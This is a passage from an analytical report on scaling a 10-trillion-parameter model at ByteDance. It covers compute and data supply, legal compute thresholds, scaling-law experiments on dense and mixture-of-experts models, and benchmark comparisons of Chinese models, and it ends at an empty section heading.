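Training a 10-trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips therefore seems possible for ByteDance, but it would use a large part of the best available hardware. The broker CITIC Securities, cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, is more optimistic and expects Chinese chips to meet the training needs of more large models in 2027.

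### The supply of training data

Zhu told the audience in December that the leading foreign laboratories may pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic, or written by a model. That total is four times what the example assumes and 13 times what Moonshot used for K2. Zhu's figure is an outsider's estimate, since those laboratories do not publish theirs, but ByteDance has strong reasons to get it right.

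钛媒体 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the stock of good, human-written public text is about 300 trillion tokens, which developers may use up between 2026 and 2032. If Zhu is right, a leading laboratory already trains on up to 100 trillion tokens of human-written text, equal to a third of that stock.

The share that a developer can obtain and wants to use is smaller. SK Telecom assembled 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text and used about half because it lacked the computing power for the rest. Its English web pages came to 9.1 trillion tokens. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* counts 3.68 trillion distinct tokens from these pages in the first stage of training. Only 0.22 trillion remained in the second stage, when the engineers selected for difficulty as well as educational value. A company with ByteDance's resources can collect much more text, but the best text is scarce for every developer.

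Synthetic text can fill the gap, but Zhu estimated that a laboratory might have to generate about 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion worth using. The rest would presumably be repetitive, wrong or too easy.

At 2 operations per active parameter for each token, a model like K3 would need about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to generate 1,000 trillion tokens, nearly twice as much as training the 10-trillion-parameter model in the example. A small model like MiniMax M2 would need only 2 × 10²⁵, but the text would probably be worse and more of it would be rejected. Chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model, so both models would need more chip time per operation than training does.

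ByteDance bans distillation, so it also has to generate the text with its own models, which its managers say are not among the best. According to Zhu, Seed is building its own data-production systems, buying data legally, and learning how to construct and filter data. ByteDance may therefore find it harder to get enough text for a 10-trillion-parameter model than enough chips. If Seed finds only 15 trillion good tokens, the training run will be short and cheap but will make poor use of most of the model's capacity.

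### Legal thresholds

Two laws that regulate the most powerful models use training compute to identify them. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

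A threshold based on parameters would select the wrong models. Alibaba's barely trained M6-10T had 10 trillion parameters but used less than a hundredth of the compute in the European threshold, and it gave no cause for concern. Llama 3.1 405B had one twenty-fifth as many parameters but used almost four times the threshold. Compute depends on both the number of active parameters and the amount of training data, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Annex XIII of the AI Act still lists the number of parameters among the criteria the European Commission may consider when designating a model below the threshold.

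The worked example is 7 to 11 times the European threshold. Even with the sparser design, training on 7 trillion tokens would pass it, so any serious 10-trillion-parameter model is bound to qualify. ByteDance would have to comply if it offered the model in the EU.

Whether the model crosses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53 depends on numbers that ByteDance has not published. With reinforcement learning at M4's share of 20 per cent, the example comes to 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations at K3's sparsity, which is above the threshold, and 8.6 × 10²⁵ at M4's, which is below it. Counting the computation used to generate synthetic data could also change the result. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes this computation in the training total, but the definition in SB 53 does not mention it. If half of the 50 trillion tokens were synthetic, and a model like K3 wrote ten for every one that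 Seed kept, generating them would add about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to lift even the sparser design above the threshold.

Fixed compute thresholds become less accurate as methods improve. With the efficiency gain Moonshot claims for K3, a developer could match the performance of a model just above either threshold using 40 per cent of the compute, and so stay below the threshold. The Commission can amend the European threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether the legislature should update the state law's definitions.

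## What controlled experiments show about size and performance

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max differ in size, training data, post-training and many details of design, so nobody can attribute a gap between their scores to size alone. In a controlled experiment, researchers isolate the effect of size by training a series of models on the same text by the same method and changing only the number of parameters. Such series are expensive, and most stop at models with less than a thirtieth of K3's parameters, so any conclusion about 10 trillion parameters is an extrapolation.

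Most of these experiments measure loss, the prediction error that training reduces. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a test text, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in six would have a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79.

### Size and data in dense models

Kaplan and colleagues ran the first large series of this kind at OpenAI in 2020, with dense models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell smoothly as the models grew, by about 5 per cent with each doubling of size, as long as there was enough training data. They also recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. By their calculations, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data.

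Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 dense models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. At the compute budgets of the time, this meant roughly 20 training tokens per parameter.

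One main reason for the disagreement was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Engineers lower it gradually during training, and a model reaches its best loss when the lowering and the training end at the same time. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of different lengths and measured the loss partway through, while the learning rate was still high. These measurements made short training look worse than it was and distorted the estimated value of more data. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run.

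The researchers then tested the new rule by training a full-sized model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

The Chinchilla study also fitted a formula for the loss:

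L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

For a dense model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the predicted loss is 1.783. This includes a data penalty of 0.069 and a size penalty of 0.024, which is the most that adding parameters could remove. Raising the size to 10 trillion parameters would cut the size penalty to 0.015, lowering the loss by about 0.008, and would take 3.6 times the compute. Doubling the data to 60 trillion tokens instead would lower the loss more, by about 0.012, with only twice the compute.

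The example extends the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to, since 10 trillion parameters is about 600 times the size of the largest model in the fit. The constants are also in dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula to individual runs recovered from a chart in the original paper and got 1.82 + 482 / N^0.35 + 2,085 / D^0.37, with the exponents rounded. By that formula, the larger model still lowers the loss by about 0.008, but doubling the data lowers it by only about 0.005. Which option helps more therefore depends on which fit is right.

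A small change in loss can also come with a larger change in ability, because loss is averaged over every token and most tokens are easy to predict. Loss is reliable for comparing training recipes, but measuring what a model can do requires other tests.

### What idle experts buy

With a mixture of experts, researchers can hold the compute fixed and add only idle parameters.

Before building K2, Moonshot trained test models that each used 8 routed experts and one shared expert per token, and varied how many experts the router could choose from. Loss fell steadily as the number of experts rose. According to *Kimi K2*, a design with 384 experts reached a loss of 1.5 with 1.69 times less compute than one with 64 experts (a saving of about 41 per cent), 1.39 times less than one with 128, and 1.15 times less than one with 256. The engineers also tried 512 experts, but settled on 384 because sparser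 models are harder to run. K3 is only slightly sparser, with 56 experts for each one chosen, compared with 48 in K2, so sparsity can explain very little of the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot claims for K3.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a study largely from Apple, varied both total size and sparsity at several fixed compute budgets. When total size was free to grow, sparser models always had lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best design had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so each token needed less compute and the model could be trained on more tokens.

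With total size fixed instead, loss fell and then rose again as sparsity increased. A small model that is very sparse uses too few parameters on each token. As total size grew, the best sparsity moved towards the extreme. But each training budget and sparsity had a best total size, and a model larger than that received too little training to use its capacity. Alibaba's M6-10T is an extreme example of a model too large for the training it received.

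Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how much an idle parameter is worth compared with one in a dense model. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, they trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute an MoE model needs. To isolate the effect of sparsity, they kept the arithmetic per token constant and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. The sparsest design, with 0.8 per cent of its experts active, had the lowest loss at every compute budget.

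They checked their predictions with a larger pair of models trained on the same trillion tokens. One was dense, with 6.1 billion parameters. The other, Ling-mini-beta, was sparse, with 17.5 billion parameters in total and 0.85 billion active. Ling-mini-beta finished with slightly lower loss and slightly better test scores, using less than a seventh of the compute. It had 2.9 times as many parameters as the dense model for roughly the same performance. A dense 10-trillion-parameter model would be far more capable than a sparse one of that size.

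The leverage grows more slowly as models become sparser. At a budget of 10²² FLOP and with experts of the best size, the fitted formula for leverage is roughly (A + 0.016)^−0.65, where A is the share of experts in use, including shared experts. The added 0.016 has little effect when A is large, but it keeps the leverage from rising above about 14 as A approaches zero.

| Share of experts in use | Efficiency leverage | Gain from the last halving |
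|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 3.6 | – |
| 6.2% | 5.2 | 1.46 times |
| 3.1% | 7.3 | 1.39 times |
| 1.6% | 9.4 | 1.29 times |
| 0.8% | 11.3 | 1.20 times |

By this count, K2 uses 2.3 per cent of its experts, K3 2.0 per cent and MiniMax M4 1.3 per cent. If the formula holds at their scale, doubling the number of experts again would make training 1.2 to 1.3 times as efficient, but would nearly double the memory needed to hold the model. Tian and colleagues also found that the leverage grows with the compute budget, which would favour sparse designs in runs as large as ByteDance's.

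### The limit set by the cluster

None of these comparisons accounts for the time spent moving data between chips. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, an Amazon paper by Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), does. It fits a scaling law to MoE models with up to 79 billion total parameters and combines it with measurements of how fast Nvidia's B200 chips run each design.

At a fixed number of operations, the sparsest design again had the lowest predicted loss, which kept falling until only 1.5 per cent of the parameters were active, the lowest share in the data. On real hardware, chips spend more time idle when running sparser models. In a calculation for 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the densest. In another, for 32 chips over five days, designs with less than 4 per cent of their parameters active could not finish the planned computation in time.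 The best choice was a less sparse model, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one could reach on the same machines. The team then trained models of up to 250 billion parameters, and the ranking reversed as predicted when they compared the models by hardware time instead of operations.

K3 activates 3.7 per cent of its parameters and Qwen3.8-Max activates 4.0 per cent, both close to that 4 per cent limit. This may be a coincidence, since the best value depends on the chips, the network between them and the time available. But that dependence does show why a company with slower connections between its chips might choose a smaller or denser model than the scaling laws recommend.

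The formula that Sarkar and colleagues fitted also favors a different balance between size and data. The table repeats the earlier example with all three formulas, and its last column shows the result of spending the larger model's extra compute on data instead. The calculation for the MoE formula assumes the same active share as K3 and experts that are about as finely divided.

| Formula | Size from 2.8 to 10 trillion | Data from 30 to 60 trillion tokens | Data from 30 to 107 trillion tokens |
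|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, dense | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, dense | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, MoE | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.033 |

The numbers are predicted reductions in loss, and can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the teams used different text. For the same compute, the original Chinchilla formula predicts a much larger gain from more data, the refitted one predicts nearly equal gains from data and size, and the MoE formula predicts a larger gain from size. Only the MoE formula was made for the right kind of model, but it too must be extrapolated from 79 billion parameters to 10 trillion, and Sarkar and colleagues note that their data do not determine several of its constants individually. Scaling laws cannot yet show whether ByteDance would gain more from a larger model or from more text.

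### How many facts a parameter can hold

Some researchers measure knowledge directly instead of loss. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. A birthplace drawn at random from 1,024 cities carries 10 bits, because identifying it takes 10 yes-or-no answers. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much of this information each model could reproduce, divided by its number of parameters, and got about 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter was stored in only 8 bits.

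At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. K3 could hold 5.6 trillion bits, and a 10-trillion-parameter model could hold 20 trillion, or 2.5 terabytes.

But the models stored 2 bits per parameter only after about 1,000 exposures to each fact. After 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. Facts on the web are repeated very unevenly, and an obscure one may appear only a few times in trillions of tokens. A real model therefore fails to retain many facts long before it reaches its capacity. In a separate study that Li cites, Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, in 100 passes.

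Morris and colleagues measured a different rate, about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random sequences. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026) question whether storage has to grow in proportion to size. They trained tiny models on sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. For each set, they searched for the narrowest model that could memorise it perfectly, carefully tuning the training settings and allowing up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. At that rate, going from 1,000 facts to 1 million would require the same increase in width as going from 1 fact to 1,000.

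It is doubtful that large models behave this way. If they did, K3 would already have far more room for facts than anyone could fill. In the experiment, the team counted the look-up table of names separately, but the table grew with the number of facts, so it may have stored some of the information. Developers also cannot show a model every fact on the web 40,000 times. The study is stronger evidence that earlier teams trained too briefly to find the true limit than that size is unimportant in practice.

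### Recall and reasoning

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding experts to a model improves its memorization much more than its reasoning. The study tested each ability with one artificial task.

The recall test trained models on phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries, with random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. A model's score was the largest book from which it could give at least 90 per cent of the numbers correctly. Total parameters determined the score. An MoE model with only 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many.

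In the reasoning test, the models had to find the shortest path between two points in an unfamiliar network of 50 points. Adding experts brought little improvement, while widening the model helped consistently. Jelassi and colleagues also proved mathematically that, for single-layer models, some network problems require a minimum width, and no number of narrower experts can make up for it. Each token passes through only a few experts, so the idle ones cannot contribute to a calculation that needs many numbers at once.

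The same pattern appeared in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. MoE models matched dense models of the same total size on questions of world knowledge but did worse on common-sense and mathematical questions. They also showed a larger gap between their scores on mathematics problems from the training data and their scores on new ones, which suggests that they had memorised more of the answers.

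Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* that adding experts can make reasoning worse. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, loss kept falling and scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, kept rising. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, rose and then fell. More active parameters delayed the decline.

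They attribute much of this to the amount of data per parameter. Reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, while recall continued to improve with fewer. Since every model received the same text, the largest ones had the least data per parameter. A 10-trillion-parameter model would need 200 trillion tokens to reach 20 per parameter. The estimate of ByteDance's training cost assumes 50 trillion, a quarter of that, which by this rule would favour recall over reasoning.

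Nakamura and colleagues applied reinforcement learning and let the models compute for longer when answering, but the sparser models did not catch up. Abnar and colleagues were more optimistic. Their sparse models also did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with equal loss, but step-by-step reasoning helped MoE models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. The two findings are compatible, because a method can help every sparse model without closing the gap between a very sparse one and a less sparse one.

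A much larger comparison from November 2026 suggests that plenty of data can nearly remove the disadvantage. K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, unrelated to Moonshot's K2. Two of them, a dense model called 32B and an MoE model with about 37 billion total parameters and under 5 billion active, were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The MoE model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every test, including reasoning and coding, with about a seventh of the active parameters.

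That is almost 600 tokens per total parameter, 30 times the level that Nakamura and colleagues recommend. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the sparse model also has two attention improvements that the dense one lacks. The sparse model also uses about 13 per cent of its parameters for each token, compared with 3.7 per cent in K3. Even so, the comparison weakens the view that sparse models are bound to reason poorly. The penalty in the smaller experiments may have come largely from too little training, a problem that becomes more likely as the total size approaches 10 trillion parameters.

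### Size and generation on the KINA benchmark

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 released models on specialist knowledge. Its benchmark, KINA, has 899 questions from 261 fields. Each question contains several statements, and the model must pick the correct combination from ten options, so guessing scores 10 per cent. The models were not trained for the experiment, but Alibaba's Qwen series comes in many sizes, and Qwen models of the same generation share much of their training, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of size.

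Among the dense Qwen3 models, a tenfold increase in size added about 7.6 percentage points, compared with 14.8 in the next generation, Qwen3.5. Jin and colleagues think improvements in training data and methods contributed substantially to the larger gain.

| Qwen3 model | Score | Nearest Qwen3.5 model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 21.5 | 4 billion | 28.5 |
| 8 billion | 22.3 | 9 billion | 30.1 |
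| 32 billion | 27.4 | 27 billion | 39.4 |
| 235 billion (22 billion active) | 29.4 | 397 billion (17 billion active) | 43.0 |

The newer 9-billion-parameter model did about as well as the older one with 235 billion. But among models of the same generation, the larger one almost always did better, so size also affected performance.

The effect of size seems to weaken in larger models. Qwen3.5's MoE model with 122 billion parameters scored 38.9, and the one with 397 billion scored 43.0, a gain of about 8 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If that rate continued, going from 2.8 trillion to 10 trillion parameters would add between 4 and 5 points. One generation of better training added at least 7 points to models of the same or slightly different size.

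KINA also shows that recall and reasoning are harder to separate in practice than in the phone-book experiment. The dense 27-billion-parameter model scored 39.4 and the sparse 122-billion-parameter model scored 38.9, a difference too small to rank them with so few questions. If total parameters alone determined the result, the sparse model should have scored much higher. Having only 10 billion active parameters may have held it back, because the questions require a model to judge several statements together as well as know the facts.

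### Gains without more parameters

Better data can increase a model's knowledge without increasing its size. Moonshot's engineers continued training an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It answered 23.8 per cent correctly after training on the original text ten times, 27.4 per cent after training ten times on a single version rephrased by another model, and 28.9 per cent after training once on each of ten different rephrasings. All three runs covered the same facts ten times, so the 5-point gain came from the variety of wording.

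Reinforcement learning can have a far larger effect on reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained its existing 671-billion-parameter base model on problems whose answers a computer could check, without first showing it worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, had the same number of parameters, but its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training.

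The same experiment shows the benefit of more computation at run time. When DeepSeek let R1-Zero attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7 per cent. Extra computation works well for problems that a model can solve some of the time. It helps much less when the model lacks a fact, because thinking longer is unlikely to produce a date the model never learned. On KINA, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.6 per cent with medium reasoning effort and 48.9 per cent with high effort.

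Web search is a better way to supply missing facts than a larger model. Jin and colleagues tested five models with web access, and all five scored higher on KINA, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about as much as the KINA trend would predict from a 3.6-fold increase in its size.

### Zhu Wenjia's claim about rare tasks

For rare facts, the experiments largely support the claim by ByteDance's Zhu Wenjia that small models reach a ceiling on unusual tasks. In the phone-book test, recall grows with total parameters. Larger models also seem to learn more from each exposure. Basareh and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tirumala and colleagues in which larger models memorised text faster and retained more of it before overfitting. A larger model therefore has an advantage with a fact that appears only a few times in training, even if a small model has room to store it.

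However, the ceiling rose by 7 to 12 points between two generations of similarly sized Qwen models, and training on rephrased text or using web search also raises it. A small model from late 2026 may therefore know more than a much larger one from 2025. Zhu's claim holds best for models of the same generation, trained on the same data and working without tools.

There is less evidence on rare tasks that require reasoning. No experiment here tested unusual tasks separately or compared models of different sizes above a trillion parameters. The closest results suggest that active parameters and data per parameter matter more than total parameters. If ByteDance reached 10 trillion by adding experts to a design like K3's while keeping active parameters at about 100 billion and using no more data, it could expect better recall but little improvement in reasoning, and possibly a decline. If it increased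 active parameters in proportion, to about 370 billion, improvement on unusual reasoning problems would be much more likely.

There is firmer evidence for Zhu's condition that a larger model is worthwhile only with much more high-quality data. Abnar et al. and Nakamura et al. both found that models performed worse when they were too large for the amount of training they received. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model would need 200 trillion tokens, which is also Zhu's estimate of what the leading foreign laboratories already use.

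## How the released models' sizes compare with their test results

The evidence above a trillion parameters comes from released models, and the scores reported by their developers are hard to compare. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives every model the same nine tests and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index.

### The index and its versions

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on 27 October. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the index. The four tests with the most weight count for 15 per cent each and cover office projects with thousands of files, changes to real software, scientific research at a command line, and recall of facts. The questions or answers are private for 60 per cent of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

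Scores from different versions of the test are not comparable. The same model, MiniMax M3, scored 55 in early June, 44 on version 4.1 nine days later, and 19 on version 5. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 60 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, and 32 on version 5.

All the scores in the table are from version 5. The scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro and the MiniMax models M3 and M4 come from its December revision, 5.0.2, and the rest come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in late October. Where both scores are known, they differ little; K3.1 Pro, for example, rose from 46 to 47. Prices are per million tokens, using Artificial Analysis' standard mix of seven parts stored input, two parts new input and one part output. A dash marks a missing figure.

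| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Date | Price | Cost per index task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | July 2026 | $2.31 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | October 2026 | $1.54 | $3.68 | 47 |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | December 2026 | $0.51 | $1.74 | 47 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | September 2026 version | $1.18 | $10.02 | 34 |
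| ERNIE 5.0 | 2.4 trillion | – | November 2025 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | August 2026 version | – | $1.77 | 23 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | – | by July 2026 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | August 2026 | $0.90 | $5.01 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | October 2026 | $0.18 | $0.60 | 32 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 428 billion | 23 billion | by October 2026 | $0.10 | $0.49 | 29 |
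| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | June 2026 | $0.22 | $1.29 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | August 2026 | $0.47 | $3.53 | 20 |

Artificial Analysis gives a version 5 score for the original K3 only at the low reasoning setting. That score, 17, is not comparable with the others, most of which come from the highest setting.

### ERNIE 5.0 and the largest Chinese model

When Baidu, the Chinese search company, announced ERNIE 5.0 in November 2025, it said the model had 2.4 trillion parameters. This contradicts the Reuters story in Asharq Al-Awsat, which named LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as China's largest models before K3, at 1.6 trillion each. Reuters may have overlooked ERNIE 5.0, or it may have counted only models with open weights, which would exclude ERNIE 5.0 because Baidu launched it as a service.

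If Baidu's figure is right, K3 was still the largest Chinese model at its release, but by 17 per cent instead of 75, and Qwen3.8-Max was only as large as a model Baidu had announced about nine months earlier. Baidu's figure does not affect the comparison between K3 and ByteDance's planned model.

### Smaller models with higher scores

The two largest models with scores, K3.1 Pro and M4, tied for first place. Among the other models, size predicts scores less well. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has about three times as many parameters as the company's V4.1 Flash, both total and active, but it scored 9 points lower and cost three times as much per task. V4.1 Flash is two months newer. GLM-5.3 also beat V4-Pro by 9 points, with less than half as many parameters, and age doesn't explain that gap because both models date from August.

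Qwen3.8 27B is a more extreme case, scoring only 3 points below V4-Pro, which is about 60 times as large. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the gap was one point on the index used in August, and gave V4-Pro's size as 1.7 trillion parameters. V4-Pro has less than twice as many active parameters, however, because Qwen3.8 27B is dense, so all its parameters are active. Despite its smaller size, Qwen3.8 27B cost twice as much per task as V4-Pro.

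Models of equal or similar size can also score very differently. M3.1 Flash has the same total and active parameters as M3 but scored 10 points higher. K3.1 Pro is 17 per cent larger than Qwen3.8-Max and has 9 per cent more active parameters, but it scored 13 points higher. M4 matched K3.1 Pro's score with 37 per cent fewer active parameters and at less than half the cost per task.

MiniMax's M4 scored 28 points higher than M3 and has 6.4 times as many total parameters. M3.1 Flash, which is no larger than M3, had already gained 10 of those points. The other 18 may come from M4's larger size, better training or both.

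### Total size, active size and release date

Each of the nine scored models can be paired with every other to count how often the one with more total parameters, more active parameters or a later release month scored higher. By chance, this would happen in about half of the pairs. Leaving out ties, the model with more total parameters scored higher in 29 of 33 pairs, the model from the later month in 25 of 28, and the model with more active parameters in 25 of 33.

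Total size and release date therefore track the scores about equally well, and active size does worse. K3.1 Pro and M4 are both very large and very new, so these data cannot separate the effect of total size from that of release date. The result also depends heavily on single models. V4-Pro accounts for three of the four pairs in which the larger model lost, so without it only one such pair would remain.

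Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gives a different impression. It uses the Progress Index, a separate scale built to track models over time. K3.1 Pro leads with 341. The next ten models all score between 318 and 327, although their sizes range from 180 billion to 2.4 trillion parameters. The largest of the ten, the downloadable Qwen3.8, shares the lowest score. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, also from Alibaba, has a thirteenth as many parameters and scored 2 points higher. But the list consists of leading models, and leaving out weaker ones can hide a relationship between size and ability.

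Many more scores would help this comparison. At the start of November, Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, found official version 5 totals for only 15 of the gallery's 110 entries.

Release date probably matters because it reflects several improvements that developers make at the same time, including more training data. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter in open models grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025.

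### Recall, agentic work and coding

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3 differ in size and can be compared task by task. K2.6, part of the K2 series, has about 1 trillion parameters. K3 scored 13 points higher on the index in use in July. Longer reasoning does not explain the gain, because K3 generated 21 per cent fewer tokens during the tests.

The recall test, AA-Omniscience, lets a model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis reported that K3 answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly, up from 33 for K2.6, but that its hallucination rate rose from 39 to 51 per cent. That rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declined, among those it did not get right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only slightly, from about 26 to 28 per cent.

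| Share of all questions | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33% | 46% |
| Wrong | about 26% | about 28% |
| Declined | about 41% | about 26% |

K3 declined far fewer questions, and its correct answers rose by nearly the same number. If K3 had only become more willing to guess, its wrong answers should have risen much more. In Li's calibration on rare facts, a tenfold increase in size added about 16 points, so a 2.7-fold increase would add about 7. If that rate holds for these questions, size could account for roughly half of the 13-point gain.

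The largest jump came in long agentic work. On AA-Briefcase, models produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents, and are ranked by Elo, a rating system from chess. Artificial Analysis gave K3 a rating of 1543, 727 points above K2.6 and 31 below Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, K3's work would beat K2.6's about 98% of the time and lose to Fable 5's about 54% of the time.

A model can make this kind of gain without more parameters. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) compares two versions of GLM with the same 744 billion total and 40 billion active parameters. The newer version scored 16 points higher on command-line tasks, 15 higher on banking customer service and 16 higher on research-level physics. Post-training strongly improves agentic skills, so it may explain more of K3's jump than size does.

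Size explains scores least in coding. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source projects, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. A single serious fault reduces a task's score to zero. According to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent and K3.1 Pro, which is five times as large, scored 25.5. According to 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), M4 later scored 33 per cent, ahead of the newer GLM-5.4 (28) and Qwen4 Max (26). On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks, K3.1 Pro beat M4 by 68 per cent to 56. K3.1 Pro and M4 are almost the same size, so the gaps between them on both tests must have other causes.

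Size is therefore more likely to be a main cause of improvement in recall than in the other two kinds of task, which agrees with the phone-book experiments. However, K3 also had newer training data than K2.6.

### Reasoning effort and test conditions

Developers let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers. This setting can change a score by as much as a new generation does, even though the model's parameters stay the same. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35 at its lowest reasoning setting and 55 at its highest, which cost eight times as much per task. GLM-5.3 scored 23 at its lowest setting and 32 at its highest. On an older version of the index, K3 scored 34 at its lowest setting and 44 at its highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*.

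The effects of reasoning effort and post-training are also hard to separate. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1 on the index as a whole, but it used 43,000 tokens per task, up from 26,000, so some of the gain probably came from longer reasoning. MiniMax expects to keep improving its model without necessarily enlarging it. Ryan Lee, its head of developer relations, said on 5 December that the company had found a way to scale up reinforcement learning further for the next version, M4.1.

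Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Developers can test a model in the harness they trained it with, while an outside tester may use one that wasn't part of its training. Raschka adds that the index consists mainly of English text tasks, so ability in Chinese, which matters to most of these companies' customers, has little effect on the total. Raschka treats the total as a broad check on a release, because readers can't tell from a difference in scores which design choice caused it.

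### Distillation from American models

Distillation makes comparisons by size harder still, because a model that has learned from a stronger one can look unusually good for its size.

Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba of distilling Claude during 2026, according to 钛媒体. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

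In talks in July, before the advisory came out, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). In the same story, an unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and no one has published a measurement of how many points distillation added to any of these models' scores.

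ByteDance bans distilling competitors' models and was not among the companies Anthropic accused. 钛媒体 gives two possible explanations, that ByteDance avoided the risk early and that its language models were not good enough to worry Anthropic. The commentary cites an unnamed worldwide ranking from August in which ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro placed 21st, K3 second and Qwen3.8-Max fourth.

### The gap to the best closed models

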